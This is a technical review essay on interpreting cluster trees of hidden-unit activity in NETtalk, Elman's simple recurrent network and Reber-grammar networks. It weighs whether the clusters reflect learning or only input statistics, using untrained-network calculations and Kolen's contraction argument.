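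These results qualify the agreement between the three NETtalk networks. Verschure thought that a fixed set of targets would always force a network into the same clusters. But two networks that finished on the same English text with the same targets had different trees because one had learned Spanish first. Small random starting weights seem to make little difference to the tree, while a previous language makes a large one. Poor learning may explain some of the difference between the trees. A Spanish-trained network moved to adult English got only 81% of the phonemes right after 25 passes, compared with 87% for a network that had started with English.

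Tenorio and colleagues concluded that the statistics of the input, including the order in which the network received it, could explain all the interesting behaviour they had seen. Their experiments don't support so strong a claim, because they didn't cluster the input statistics directly. Neither they nor the two NETtalk papers of 1987 reported an untrained control.

A rough calculation partly fills this gap. The NETtalk and Purdue networks both started with random weights spread evenly between −0.3 and 0.3, a variance of 0.03. Suppose we change only the middle letter of a window. The total input to each hidden unit changes by the difference between two such weights, typically about √0.06, or 0.24. The slope of the S-shaped function is about a quarter near zero, so the unit's activity changes by about 0.06. Over 80 units, this amounts to a distance of √80 × 0.06, or roughly 0.55. For two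 windows with no letters in common, the distance would be about √7 times as large, or 1.4.

In the Purdue network, the two main English clusters were 2.8 apart after five training passes and 3.4 apart after twenty-five. The scale of the original NETtalk tree extends to a similar distance, 3.5. The starting weights can't produce distances this large, so training did pull the groups apart.

It is less certain that training produced the groups. Plate's warning about averaging applies here too. In English the neighbours of a vowel letter are mostly consonants, and those of a consonant letter are more often vowels, so the averages for two vowels may be similar without any learning. An untrained NETtalk might well produce the same split at a fraction of the height. Anyone with the dictionary could check this by averaging the 203 input values for each letter-to-sound pair and clustering the 79 results.

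## Elman's tree of word categories

NETtalk's output code already separated vowels from consonants. The word simulation in *Finding Structure in Time* used one-hot codes for both the input and the target, so only word order could distinguish nouns from verbs. The coding therefore can't explain Elman's tree, but the averaging might, as Tony Plate had warned.

### Ten thousand short sentences

A small program wrote the training text. It chose a template at random, such as human noun + eating verb + food noun, and filled each slot with a random word of the right class, which gave sentences like "girl eat bread". The vocabulary had 18 nouns and 11 verbs. Some words belonged to more than one class. "Break", for example, was both a verb of destruction and a verb like "move", which can do without an object. Elman's text mentions 15 templates, but his table lists 16:

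| Subject | What can follow it |
|---|---|
| Human | eat + food; perceive + inanimate; destroy + breakable; transitive verb + human; move or break + inanimate; move or break alone; intransitive verb alone |
| Animate | eat + food; transitive verb + animate; move or break + inanimate; move or break alone |
| Inanimate | move or break alone |
| Large animal | destroy + breakable; eat + human; eat + animate; eat + food |

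The length of the text is also uncertain. The published paper gives it as 27,534 words in some places, 27,354 in others and 27,454 in one. A preprint by Elman gives 27,354 for the simulation and 27,454 for a later analysis. If the program chose equally among the 16 templates in the table, three quarters of the sentences would have three words and the rest two, so 10,000 sentences would contain about 27,500 words, with a standard deviation of 43. That fits 27,534 and 27,454 but not 27,354. With 15 templates, leaving out one of the three-word ones, the expected total is about 27,333, which fits 27,354 well. Elman may have had two versions of the text, but none of his conclusions depends on which one he used.

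The program ran the sentences together without punctuation, so nothing marked where one ended and the next began. The simple recurrent network had 31 input units, 150 hidden units and 31 output units. Two units in each of the input and output layers were spare. The network went through the whole text six times, predicting the next word at every step.

Nobody could predict the next word exactly, because the program chose it partly at random. A network with all its output units off would have an error of 1.0 on Elman's measure, and his trained network got 0.88, which looks poor. He therefore compared its output with the true likelihoods of the next word. To get these for each point in a sentence, he found every sentence in the text that was identical up to that point and counted the words that came next. The cosine of the angle between the output and this list of likelihoods is 1 when the proportions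 match perfectly. The mean cosine was 0.916, with a standard deviation of 0.123. On these templates, a network that ignored its input and always gave the overall frequency of each word would score roughly 0.6, so Elman's network had learned a good deal about which words follow which.

### Nouns, verbs and their subdivisions

Elman then froze the weights, ran the text through the network once more and saved the hidden activity for every word. He averaged the vectors for all occurrences of each word and clustered the 29 averages. He didn't state his distance measure or linkage.

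The top fork separated all the verbs from all the nouns. The nouns divided into animate and inanimate, and then further:

| Branch | Group | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Animate | Humans | man, woman, boy, girl |
| Animate | Large animals | dragon, monster, lion |
| Animate | Small animals | cat, mouse, dog |
| Inanimate | Food | bread, cookie, sandwich |
| Inanimate | Breakable things | glass, plate |
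| Inanimate | Others | book, rock, car |

The two animal groups joined each other before joining the humans. Elman described the last inanimate group as nouns that could be the subject of a verb with no agent, as in "rock move".

Elman divided the verbs into those that always take an object, those that never do and those that sometimes do. This part of the tree is less tidy. "Move" and "break" fill the same slot in the templates, but "move" joined "smell" or "see", which always take an object, before it joined "break". The handbook chapter *The Simple Recurrent Network* also notes that some verbs are not perfectly classified.

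Elman wrote that the network had discovered these categories and that they form a "soft" hierarchy. Nearby vectors make up small classes and larger regions make up broader ones, with no sharp boundaries between them. He stressed that the network had no access to the words' meanings, and McClelland compared its task to learning a language by listening to the radio.

Elman's program had used these categories to write the training sentences, although Thornton described the network's training as "a diet of raw English sentences". Every noun group in the tree corresponds to a class in the program, or to what remains of a larger class after the smaller ones are taken out. The tree therefore shows that the hidden layer recovered much of a known grammar from word order, but not that the same procedure would find the categories of a natural language.

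### What averaging does without learning

Plate's argument, that words with similar predecessors will have similar averages, becomes exact in a simplified network. Drop the S-shaped function and the thresholds, so that

h(t) = W x(t) + U h(t − 1)

With a one-hot code, the term W x(t) is just the set of weights leading from the current word's own input unit. Call this a(w), the input effect of word w. Averaging the hidden activity over all the occurrences of w gives

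m(w) = a(w) + U p(w)

where p(w) is the average state of the network just before w arrives. The difference between the averages for two words w and v is therefore

m(w) − m(v) = [a(w) − a(v)] + U [p(w) − p(v)]

If w and v follow the same contexts equally often, p(w) and p(v) are equal and the second term is zero, though it generally isn't when their contexts differ. Words with similar predecessors therefore tend to have closer averages, whatever the weights in U.

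The effect can be estimated for random weights. Suppose the network has N hidden units, the input weights have a variance of σ², and U multiplies the squared length of a typical vector by g². Counting only the effect of the word immediately before, the squared distance between the two averages is approximately

Nσ² (2 + g²D), where D = Σᵤ [P(u before w) − P(u before v)]²

The sum runs over all the words u in the vocabulary, and P(u before w) is the proportion of w's occurrences that follow u. The 2 comes from the two input effects. This term is about the same for every pair of words, because random weights don't systematically make "cat" more like "dog" than like "smash". Any grouping comes from D, which is 0 for two words with identical predecessors. An untrained network's averages therefore contain an approximate record of how often each word follows each other word.

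How blurred the copy is depends on the recurrent weights. Elman did not report the range of his starting weights, and the handbook chapter describes them only as small and random. If they ran from −0.3 to 0.3, as in NETtalk, their variance was 0.03. The slope of the S-shaped function is at most a quarter, so g² would be at most (1/4)² × 150 × 0.03, or about 0.28. Random differences between the input effects would make the 2 vary by about 0.2 from pair to pair. Even a large D of 0.67 would add only 0.19, which is no more than this random variation.

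Plate was therefore right that the grouping can occur without learning, but it would be faint with small starting weights. It would be much clearer in a network with strong recurrent weights. If those weights had grown during training, averaging could exaggerate similarities that the network had partly learned.

### Which branches the templates could supply

Working out which groups could arise this way requires knowing which words precede which, but Elman's table gives only examples of each class. Zhang's *A Faster Structured-Tag Word-Classification Method* gives full lists, which include "break" as a food, with an exclamation mark and a question mark beside it. The entry probably comes from a misprint in Elman's published table, which has "cookie, break" where the preprint has "cookie, sandwich".

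Without that entry, and with all 16 templates equally likely, the nouns have these predecessors:

| Nouns | First in sentence | After "eat" | After "break" or "smash" | After "move" | After another verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 75% | 12% | 0% | 0% | 12% |
| Small animals | 67% | 17% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Large animals | 90% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| book, rock, car | 25% | 0% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
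| Food | 8% | 67% | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| Breakable things | 8% | 0% | 75% | 8% | 8% |

These figures are approximate, because the lists don't match Elman's program exactly. His sample of the training text includes "dog move mouse", which the lists don't allow. His description of "book", "rock" and "car" also suggests that food and breakable things could not be subjects. If so, food would follow "eat" even more often than the table shows.

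The food and breakable groups are the easiest to explain without appealing to learning. Two thirds of the occurrences of "bread" come straight after "eat", so most of the vectors in its average carry a trace of "eat", and the same is true of "cookie" and "sandwich". Three quarters of the occurrences of "glass" and "plate" follow "break" or "smash". The animate nouns also share a context, since they mostly occur at the start of a sentence.

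The higher branches are harder to obtain, as the values of D for a few pairs of words suggest:

| Pair | D |
|---|---|
| man, cat | 0.003 |
| cat, lion | 0.02 |
| man, move | 0.09 |
| man, book | 0.14 |
| man, think | 0.24 |
| think, eat | 0.28 |
| man, bread | 0.32 |
| bread, glass | 0.67 |

If words are compared by the words that come just before them, "man" is closer to the verb "move" than to the noun "bread", and "think" is closer to "man" than to "eat". A tree based on these distances wouldn't cleanly separate nouns from verbs. All verbs follow nouns, but they follow different ones. "Think" always follows a human, while "eat" follows a large animal two times out of three. In a random network, the effects of "man" and "lion" are no more alike than those of any other two words, even though both are nouns.

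Training can change this. If the network learns to enter similar states after "man" and "lion", because both lead to verbs, then "think" and "eat" will have similar contexts. The broad division between nouns and verbs may therefore be better evidence of learning than the small group of foods. A longer memory would weaken this argument, because the word two places before a verb is always the last word of the previous sentence. That word is equally random for every verb, so retaining it would also tend to group the verbs. With the small weights assumed above, though, it would have little influence.

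It is unclear why the tree joins small and large animals in one branch. Small animals resemble humans more than they resemble large animals, both in the words that precede them and in the verbs that follow them. When large animals are subjects, "eat" follows about 63% of the time, compared with 25% for small animals and 16% for humans. Elman suggested that the network had inferred the class of large animals from the words that always precede "chase", "break" and "smash", but humans can precede these verbs too. His program may have used different word lists, or the network may have picked up a less obvious pattern. He showed the tree for only one network, so the branch could also be due to chance.

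### The same categories without a hidden layer

Chater and Conkey (1992), in *Finding Linguistic Structure with Recurrent Neural Networks*, repeated the simulation with 29 words and 150 hidden units. Their network's predictions had an error of 0.2 against the true likelihoods, compared with the 0.05 they quoted for Elman. They thought the difference might be due to their one-hot code, because they believed Elman had represented words by random patterns of bits. But Elman also gave each word a single bit of its own, so the code can't be the explanation.

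When they averaged the hidden vectors for each current word, as Elman had done, they got a poorer tree that separated nouns from verbs badly and mixed up some of the smaller classes. They then averaged the same vectors by the next word and got a much better tree, with clearly separated nouns and verbs and well-defined types of noun.

This second average is p(w), the average state just before w arrives. Chater and Conkey had isolated the part of Elman's average that Plate had warned about, and it reflected the categories better than the whole average did. The result shows that a word's place in such a tree can depend largely on the states that precede the word, rather than on how the network responds to it. Because their network was trained, the result doesn't show that p(w) would be equally informative with random weights.

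Chater and Conkey also built a tree without a network. They clustered words by the probabilities of the words that could follow each one, and the result closely resembled the tree from their hidden units. They reported similar results from the probabilities of the preceding words, which suggests that a fairly clean division may be possible without learning if the clustering method suits the data. They concluded that the limits of the tree came from the statistics of the text, and predicted that a training method that traced errors back through several steps would give very similar clusters.

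Zhang classified the words of the same grammar with a method that McMahon had introduced in a 1994 thesis. The method repeatedly splits the vocabulary in two, choosing the classes so that the class of one word gives as much information as possible about the class of the next. It uses only counts of adjacent pairs of words. McMahon's run on 10,000 sentences had mixed humans with small animals, two groups that appear next to very similar words. Zhang's implementation classified the words well in seven out of eight runs on texts of that length. Two modified versions, which removed the random starting point, worked consistently with texts as short as 2,000 sentences.

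A more recent example, *Neural Network based Successor Representations of Space and Language* (2022), plotted both the true transition probabilities between 40 words and those learned by a network. The word classes formed separate clusters in both plots.

Thornton concluded from results like these that cluster analyses like Elman's mainly reveal the statistics of the training environment. He relied on work by Finch and Chater, who had recovered linguistic categories from a large collection of newsgroup messages by counting which words appeared within two places of each word. He argued that if counting is enough to recover such categories, Elman's tree is not evidence that the network's architecture matters.

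Thornton's argument goes a little too far. The network began with 29 codes that were all equally different from one another, and its accurate predictions show that it learned the statistics from examples. Elman had also said that any generalizations about word classes must come from co-occurrence statistics, so he and Thornton agreed on their source. But because anyone can obtain the tree by counting pairs of words, it can't show that the network learned anything beyond those pairs.

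### Clustering every occurrence

Elman answered Plate by clustering the individual tokens. The 27,454 vectors gave about 377 million pairs to compare, and the tree was far too large to print. He reported that its upper part would be identical to the tree of averages, and that each word's branch would continue into the word's separate occurrences. No token fell in another word's branch.

Elman showed that each word had its own region of the state space, which is the result Plate had asked for. This rules out a serious problem with averages, which can look orderly even when the vectors behind them are scattered all over the space. If tokens of "boy" had been mixed with tokens of "bread", the average for "boy" would not have described any definite region.

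An untrained network with small weights would also pass Elman's test, so the test doesn't show that the network learned these regions. In the simplified network, two tokens of the same word share the input effect a(w) and differ only because of what came before. With random weights and entirely different pasts, the squared distance between them is about Nσ² × 2g²/(1 − g²), or 0.78Nσ² when g² is 0.28. The squared distance between two tokens of different words is about 2Nσ², even if their pasts are identical. Research on untrained recurrent networks supports this conclusion. Kolen found clusters in randomly generated networks, and Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková, in *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, found that with small starting weights the clusters correspond to recent inputs.

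The token tree doesn't provide independent support for the upper branches either. Let s(w) be the average squared distance between the tokens of w and their mean. For any two words, the average squared distance between a token of w and a token of v is exactly

|m(w) − m(v)|² + s(w) + s(v)

The first part is the squared distance between the two averages. If averaging brings "bread" and "cookie" together because both follow "eat", their tokens will also be closer together on average. The two trees should therefore be similar whether the categories came from learning or from the order of the words. To separate the two explanations, Elman could have compared tokens of different words in the same context, such as "boy" and "bread" straight after "eat". Because the preceding word would be the same, any difference between the tokens would come mainly from the words themselves.

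### "Boy" and "girl" in context

Elman printed two small pieces of the token tree, showing some of the occurrences of "boy" and "girl". With a few exceptions, tokens at the start of a sentence grouped together, as did tokens at the end. The sentence-final tokens were also arranged by the words before them. The handbook chapter describes the same division as a large cluster of subjects in the middle, with mostly objects on either side.

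The trees for the two words were arranged similarly. Elman saw this as a way to represent both a type and its tokens. All occurrences of "boy" fall in one region, which identifies them as the same word, but the exact position of each occurrence reflects its context. Traditional symbolic systems often distinguish tokens by attaching an index to a symbol, so that John₁ and John₂ are two mentions of John. Elman wrote that in his network, John₁ is related to John₂ in space as Mary₁ is to Mary₂.

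Some of this follows from the network's design. In the simplified version, the difference between the states for "boy" in two contexts is U times the difference between the two previous states. This doesn't depend on the word, so the difference is exactly the same for "girl". A linear network with random weights would therefore have perfectly parallel arrangements of tokens. In the real network, the S-shaped function bends the pattern, but the basic parallelism requires no learning. No two tokens of a word were identical, which is also unsurprising, since any difference in the past leaves some trace in the context units.

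The grouping of subjects is more informative. A sentence-initial "boy" can follow "bread", "glass", "move", "sleep" or almost any other word, because consecutive sentences are unrelated. In a random network, these different preceding words would scatter the subject tokens rather than group them. Elman explained that before a subject the network can usefully predict only that a noun will come. If it had learned to treat the ends of sentences alike, "boy" would start from a similar state each time. The grouping is probably the best evidence in the simulation that training reorganized the hidden layer, although it rests on a selection of tokens of two words.

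### A new word in place of "man"

For his last test, Elman invented a word, "zog". He generated another 10,000 sentences in which "zog" replaced "man" everywhere, and ran them through the trained network once with the weights frozen. In the new tree, "zog" had the same relationship to the other words as "man" did in the old one.

"Zog" needed a code that the network had not seen, presumably one of the two spare input units. Those units had been off throughout training, so backpropagation would have left their weights to the hidden layer at their random starting values. The code therefore could not have identified "zog" as a human noun, and the word's place in the tree must have come from its context.

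Elman interpreted this as a kind of intelligent guess. In some contexts the trained network predicts "man" or a very similar word, and its hidden activity already reflects that prediction when "zog" arrives. He compared this to how people use word order to guess what an unfamiliar word means.

The result also fits Plate's explanation. Elman replaced "man" with "zog", which gave "zog" exactly the same predecessors, so p(zog) was practically the same as the old p(man). In the simplified network, the average for "zog" is a(zog) + U p(man), which tends to lie near the averages of other words with similar predecessors even if U is random. The test confirms that context can place a word in the tree, but it doesn't favor either explanation, because both depend on this.

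The words for humans and small animals have nearly the same immediate predecessors, with a D of only 0.003, so averaging over random states would distinguish them poorly. The trained network nonetheless placed "zog" where "man" had been, which suggests that its states contained more than a trace of the last word. This slightly favors Elman, but the evidence comes from a single new word.

Elman reported only the tree, but the network's predictions after "zog" would have been a better test of whether it treated the word as a human noun. If it did, it should have predicted "think", "sleep" and "exist" more strongly after "zog" than after a new word that replaced "cat", because only human nouns are subjects of these verbs in the templates.

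### The missing control

The most direct test would be to run the same text through Elman's network before training, average the hidden vectors and cluster them. Nobody seems to have published this control for his simulation. Chater and Conkey repeated the simulation and included trees made from the text alone, but none from an untrained network.

The closest substitute is a 2007 article by Čerňanský, Makula and Beňušková, whose abstract appears in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography. They examined simple recurrent networks before and after training on sentences with recursive structure, in which one clause can contain another. The hidden states already formed meaningful clusters before training, but these reflected sequences of individual words. Training reorganized the states by word categories and their grammatical subcategories.

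If the same is true of Elman's network, it had separate regions for individual words before training, and training brought the words of each category together. But the 2007 study used different sentences and analyzed the states of individual tokens, so it doesn't show how much of Elman's tree an untrained network would produce if its states were averaged by word.

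## Networks trained on a small finite-state grammar

A finite-state grammar specifies what a network has to remember to predict the next symbol, unlike the word classes in Elman's program, with which he could compare his tree. The grammar is a fixed set of states joined by arrows, each labelled with a letter, and any route from start to end spells a legal string. As Kolen notes in *Fool's Gold*, two states count as the same if and only if they give the same outputs for all possible future inputs. A network therefore has to distinguish two beginnings of a string only if they allow different continuations. An analyst can check the clusters against the grammar's states instead of judging whether a tree looks sensible.

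### The grammar and the network

Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland, in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, used a grammar that the psychologist Arthur Reber had devised in the 1960s to study how people learn artificial languages. It has six states and five letters:

| State | What can come next |
|---|---|
| 0 (start) | T, leading to state 1; P, leading to state 2 |
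| 1 | S, staying in state 1; X, leading to state 3 |
| 2 | T, staying in state 2; V, leading to state 4 |
| 3 | X, leading to state 2; S, leading to state 5 |
| 4 | P, leading to state 3; V, leading to state 5 |
| 5 | the end of the string |

The shortest strings are TXS and PVV. Loops allow longer ones, such as TSXXTVPS, with no upper limit on length. Every letter appears on two arrows, so the current letter alone doesn't determine the state. After TX, for example, the next letter is S or X, but after TXX it is T or V.

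States 1 and 3 are the hardest to tell apart, because both allow S or X next. But an S from state 1 leads back to state 1, while an S from state 3 ends the string. A network that gave both states the same hidden pattern would predict the next letter correctly but get the one after it wrong.

The simple recurrent network had a one-hot code for the letters and only three hidden units. It learned to predict the next letter from 60,000 random strings, in which the two arrows leaving each state were equally likely. If a letter follows with probability p and its output unit has activity a, the expected squared error is

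p(1 − a)² + (1 − p)a²

The derivative is 2a − 2p, so the error is smallest when a = p. A perfect network would give each of the two legal letters an activity of 0.5, but some activities fell as low as 0.3. In *Graded State Machines*, Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1991) attributed this to momentum, which carries part of each weight change over to the next. They counted a letter as predicted if its activity was above 0.3.

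By this criterion, the network accepted all 20,000 grammatical strings. It also accepted the 0.3% of 70,000 random strings that were grammatical and rejected the rest. The random test is easier than it sounds because four of the six possible first symbols are illegal, so about two thirds of the strings fail at the first symbol, and roughly three quarters of the grammatical ones would be either TXS or PVV. In a harder test with strings of over 100 letters, the network also predicted every legal letter and no others at each step.

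### From letters to states

To follow learning, Servan-Schreiber and colleagues clustered the hidden patterns of another network before training, after 100 passes through its training strings and after 700. This network learned 12 strings from a reduced grammar that starts at state 1. The activity levels printed in their technical report, *Encoding Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks* (1989), show that it had 15 hidden units. The tree made after 60,000 strings therefore comes from a network with a different grammar and a different size, as well as a different amount of training.

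Before training, the tree already had a separate cluster for each letter, subdivided by the preceding letters. The distances were small, with a scale that reached only 0.6. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues pointed out that the subdivisions came from the context units. Kolen later used this tree to challenge the usual interpretation of trained clusters.

After 100 passes the patterns still grouped by letter, but letters with similar successors had moved closer together. P, S and the start symbol formed one group, since X or S can follow each of them. T and V formed another, since V can follow both. The traces of earlier letters had almost disappeared. The network produced nearly identical patterns for the first and final S of a string, although only the final S can end the string.

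The printed activity levels show that context had very little effect on the hidden units. The patterns on the context units were about 0.2 apart before these two S's, but the hidden patterns after them were about 0.03 apart. The same rough calculation as for Elman's network, with random starting weights between −0.5 and 0.5, gives about 0.06, so training seems to have reduced the effect of context more than the architecture would on its own. According to the paper, the hidden patterns, and so the context, keep changing early in training. Adjustments to the context weights therefore cancel out, while the link between a letter and its possible successors stays the same and is easy to learn.

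By 700 passes, the tree clearly separated the two occurrences of each repeated letter. The final S now clustered with the final V, which also predicts the end of the string. The overall distances had more than doubled.

In *Graded State Machines*, Servan-Schreiber and colleagues found a similar progression using regression analysis instead of clusters. They trained a network with 15 hidden units on all 43 strings of three to eight letters. Every 50 passes, they compared its average predictions with the true probabilities of the next letter, given different amounts of context. At 50 and 100 passes, probabilities based on the current letter alone fitted the predictions best. Later, those based on two letters fitted best, then three, and so on.

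After 60,000 strings from the full grammar, the tree for the network with three hidden units grouped the patterns by grammar state, regardless of the current letter. A similar network trained on 200,000 strings gave the same result. Its patterns for the first few steps of one string show how it solved the problem:

| String so far | State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Main predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
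| start symbol only | 0 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 | T 0.53, P 0.38 |
| T | 1 | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.28 | X 0.56, S 0.39 |
| TX | 3 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.93 | S 0.44, X 0.37 |
| TXX | 2 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.99 | V 0.55, T 0.50 |

In these four patterns, unit 1 is active when S or X can come next. Unit 3 distinguishes state 1 from state 3. This distinction has little effect on the current prediction, but it lets the network respond differently to the next letter.

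The clusters matched the grammar closely but not exactly. Within the cluster for state 5, strings ending in VV, PS and SXS formed separate groups, although a conventional automaton would be in the same state after all of them. Training did not require the network to preserve these differences, so Servan-Schreiber and colleagues attributed them to the recurrent architecture.

### Three hidden units and fifteen

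A network with 15 hidden units learned the same task faster, reaching the same standard of recognition after 20,000 strings. Its tree, however, was quite different:

| State | Letters that lead to it | With 3 hidden units | With 15 hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T, S | one cluster | divided by letter |
| 2 | P, T, X | one cluster | divided by letter |
| 3 | X, P | one cluster | divided by letter |
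| 4 | V | one cluster | one cluster |
| 5 | S, V | one cluster | one cluster |

State 4 was almost bound to have a single cluster, since only one arrow leads to it. Of the four states that the network could reach by different letters, only state 5 had a single cluster, and the string ends after state 5, so the network has no more information to retain.

Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland (1989), in *Finite State Automata and Simple Recurrent Networks*, concluded that a network can reproduce a grammar's behaviour without reproducing its states. They found a close match between the network's states and the grammar's only when there were very few hidden units. The 1991 paper called the match "rather the exception than the rule".

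The size of the hidden layer affects how similar the hidden patterns for the same state become. Each of the network's seven output units received a weighted sum of the hidden activities. With 15 hidden units, the hidden pattern can change in at least 15 − 7 = 8 independent directions without affecting the current prediction. With three hidden units, there are generally no such directions, so any difference between two patterns for the same state changes the prediction and tends to add to the error. Training therefore pushes the patterns together.

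Too few hidden units can also cause mistakes. Some of the networks with three hidden units developed almost the same pattern for states 1 and 3, so they couldn't distinguish the first X in a string from the second. Their cluster trees would still have grouped the patterns by prediction, even though the networks had failed to learn the grammar.

Servan-Schreiber and colleagues trained another network with 15 hidden units on 21 strings of at most eight letters. After TSSXXV, the next letter can be P or V, but after TSSSXXV only V fits within the limit. The network learned this difference, giving P and V activities of 0.54 and 0.48 in the first case and 0.02 and 0.97 in the second. Just before the V, the hidden patterns for the two strings were 0.47 apart, and just after it they were 0.53 apart. This network therefore preserved a difference that began several letters earlier, whereas the network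 trained for 100 passes had nearly erased such differences.

The tree for this network also divided the final V's by path, even though only the end of the string can follow them. Some of its forks therefore reflect distinctions that made no difference to the network's predictions, and the tree alone doesn't show which ones.

### Where to cut the tree

The number of states an analyst finds in a tree depends on the height at which they cut it. For the four patterns printed for the network with three hidden units, complete linkage merges states 1 and 3 at a distance of 0.66, then states 0 and 2 at 0.90, and joins the two pairs at 1.11. A cut at 0.5 gives the correct four states, but a cut at 0.8 gives only three, because states 1 and 3 have already merged.

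The cut at 0.8 is a reasonable way to group the patterns by their next letters, but it doesn't give a working automaton. An X would sometimes leave the automaton in the combined state and sometimes take it to state 2, with nothing to determine which. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) warned in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* that using too few clusters can make a deterministic network look random in this way.

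A very low cut has the opposite problem, because it turns the small differences between strings ending in VV and PS into separate states. At the extreme, every distinct pattern becomes a state. No standard height avoids both problems. Even the range of possible distances depends on the number of hidden units, with a maximum of √3 (about 1.7) for three units and √15 (about 3.9) for fifteen.

Small forks in the tree may also contain essential information. In a further experiment, the last letter of each string had to match the first, with a modified Reber string in between. A conventional automaton would need two copies of every state in the middle, one for each first letter. In the tree, corresponding positions in the two copies appeared next to each other, separated only by a small difference that depended on the first letter. Cutting the tree above these small forks would recover the grammar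 of the middle section but lose the information needed to predict the last letter.

Whether the network preserved this information depended on the training strings. When the middle sections had the same probabilities after either first letter, it correctly predicted the last letter 75% of the time. When one arrow in each copy was more likely than its alternative, and the favoured arrow differed between the copies, it scored 100%, even on test strings without this bias.

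Giles, Miller and colleagues later turned clusters into working automata in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*. They divided the range of each hidden unit into q equal parts, which split the state space into boxes. They treated each box that the network visited as a state and recorded which letters led from one state to another. A standard algorithm then merged states that responded the same way to all later input, however far apart they were in the hidden layer. For a grammar that rejects any string with three 0s in a row, the number of states before merging increased with q, but once the network had learned the grammar, merging always reduced them to the correct four.

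The method was less reliable for a randomly generated grammar with ten states. Some values of q gave the correct automaton, but others gave different ones, usually with more than 100 states. Giles and colleagues chose the small automaton that appeared most often across networks and values of q, then confirmed it against the actual grammar.

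## Clusters in recurrent networks that have not been trained

The network of Servan-Schreiber and colleagues had a cluster for each letter before training. Kolen built his 1994 paper around this observation. He argued that recurrent networks form clusters with or without training, so applying cluster analysis to them is not justified. To show this, he fed strings from the Reber grammar to a simple recurrent network with random, untrained weights.

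### Kolen's random network

The network had only two hidden units, which let Kolen plot its states on a page. With one pair of numbers for each letter, the SRN's update rule becomes

h(t) = g(U h(t − 1) + c)

where U is the 2 × 2 matrix of recurrent weights and c is what the current letter adds to the two units' totals. Kolen drew U and the five c's from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. He then recorded the hidden activities for every Reber string of up to eight letters.

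The untrained network's hidden states formed compact clusters, and the cluster tree grouped strings with the same last two letters. In the Reber grammar, those two letters determine the grammar state. For example, strings ending in TX are in state 3 and strings ending in XX are in state 2. Someone who saw only the labelled tree could easily have concluded that the network had learned the grammar.

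In the grammar that Servan-Schreiber and colleagues used, the last two letters always determine the state. Kolen's tree contains one exception, PV, which appears under both state 4 and state 5. His labels fit a grammar in which P leads from state 3 to state 4 instead of from 4 to 3, so he may have reversed an arrow.

Kolen printed his weights, so anyone can follow a few strings through the network. Starting from 0.5 on both units gives these states:

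| String | Grammar state | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 1 | 0.239 | 0.865 |
| TS | 1 | 0.127 | 0.787 |
| TSS | 1 | 0.136 | 0.766 |
| TSSS | 1 | 0.137 | 0.765 |
| TXS | 5 | 0.147 | 0.755 |
| TSXS | 5 | 0.148 | 0.755 |
| PVV | 5 | 0.607 | 0.927 |

TSS and TSSS are less than 0.001 apart, and so are TXS and TSXS, so a tree would show two very tight clusters. But TXS is only 0.015 from TSS, which belongs to a different grammar state, and 0.49 from PVV, which belongs to the same state. The small clusters match the grammar's states because they match pairs of letters. The larger clusters mostly group strings by their last letter.

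States this close together would be hard to use. After TSS the string has to continue, and after TXS it has to end, so the output units must respond differently to the two. Moving an output unit's activity from 0.1 to 0.9 takes a change of 2 ln 9, or about 4.4, in its total input. Over a distance of 0.015, that requires an output weight vector with a magnitude of about 290.

Kolen also fed the network random letters, each with a probability of 0.2. He discarded the first 100 states and plotted the next 500. The plot looked much like the one for legal strings. He noted that output units, which can only divide the state space with flat boundaries, would have difficulty separating legal strings from illegal ones.

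He nonetheless concluded that the clusters, "the single most cited 'discovery' attributed to recurrent network training", did not depend on training. In his view, a network that learns the task seems mainly to adjust how its output units respond to the states. He argued that, because the states cluster by themselves, one can always construct an output function that gives each cluster the right label. He acknowledged that this function may have to give several separate regions the same label, which a single layer of output units often can't do.

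### Why the states cluster

Kolen explained the clusters with the theory of iterated function systems, which studies what happens when a process repeatedly applies functions from a fixed set. His example has three functions, each of which moves a point (x, y) in a square:

- to (0.5x, 0.5y + 0.5), in the top left quarter
- to (0.5x, 0.5y), in the bottom left quarter
- to (0.5x + 0.5, 0.5y), in the bottom right quarter

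Applying the three functions repeatedly in random order traces out the Sierpinski triangle, a figure made of three half-size copies of itself. The last function applied determines which of the three copies the point is in, the last two determine which of nine smaller copies it is in, and so on. A point's position therefore reflects the order in which the functions were applied, with the most recent having the largest effect. A recurrent network with a finite set of inputs works in much the same way, with one function for each input.

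The argument requires functions that shrink distances. In an SRN the shrinking comes from the S-shaped function, whose slope is never more than 1/4. Suppose the network could be in either of two states, h and h′, and receives the same input in both cases. The input adds the same amount to both sets of totals, so the totals differ by U(h − h′). Let ‖U‖, the norm of U, be the largest factor by which U can lengthen any vector. The distance between the two new states is then at most

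¼ ‖U‖ |h − h′| = L |h − h′|, where L = ‖U‖ / 4

If the norm is below 4, L is below 1 and every shared input brings the states closer together. Mathematicians call such a function a contraction. After k shared inputs, the distance is at most Lᵏ times what it was before. Since no two states of N units can be more than √N apart, two histories that share their last k inputs must end within

Lᵏ √N

of each other, however different they were before that. For two units and a norm of 2, L is 0.5, and three shared letters bring the states within 0.5³ × 1.41, or about 0.18. Kolen's matrix has a norm of about 1.09, so L is about 0.27 and the limits are tighter:

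| Shared letters | Limit for norm 2 | Limit for Kolen's weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

The actual distances are usually much smaller than these, because the slope is often well below 1/4 and the states rarely start at opposite corners of the space.

The limit explains why similar recent histories lead to nearby states, but not why different histories lead to distant ones. For clusters to form, different letters must also send the network to separate regions. Kolen wrote that clustering follows automatically once these regions stop overlapping. Because most networks start with small weights, he suggested that much of their learning time passes before the regions separate.

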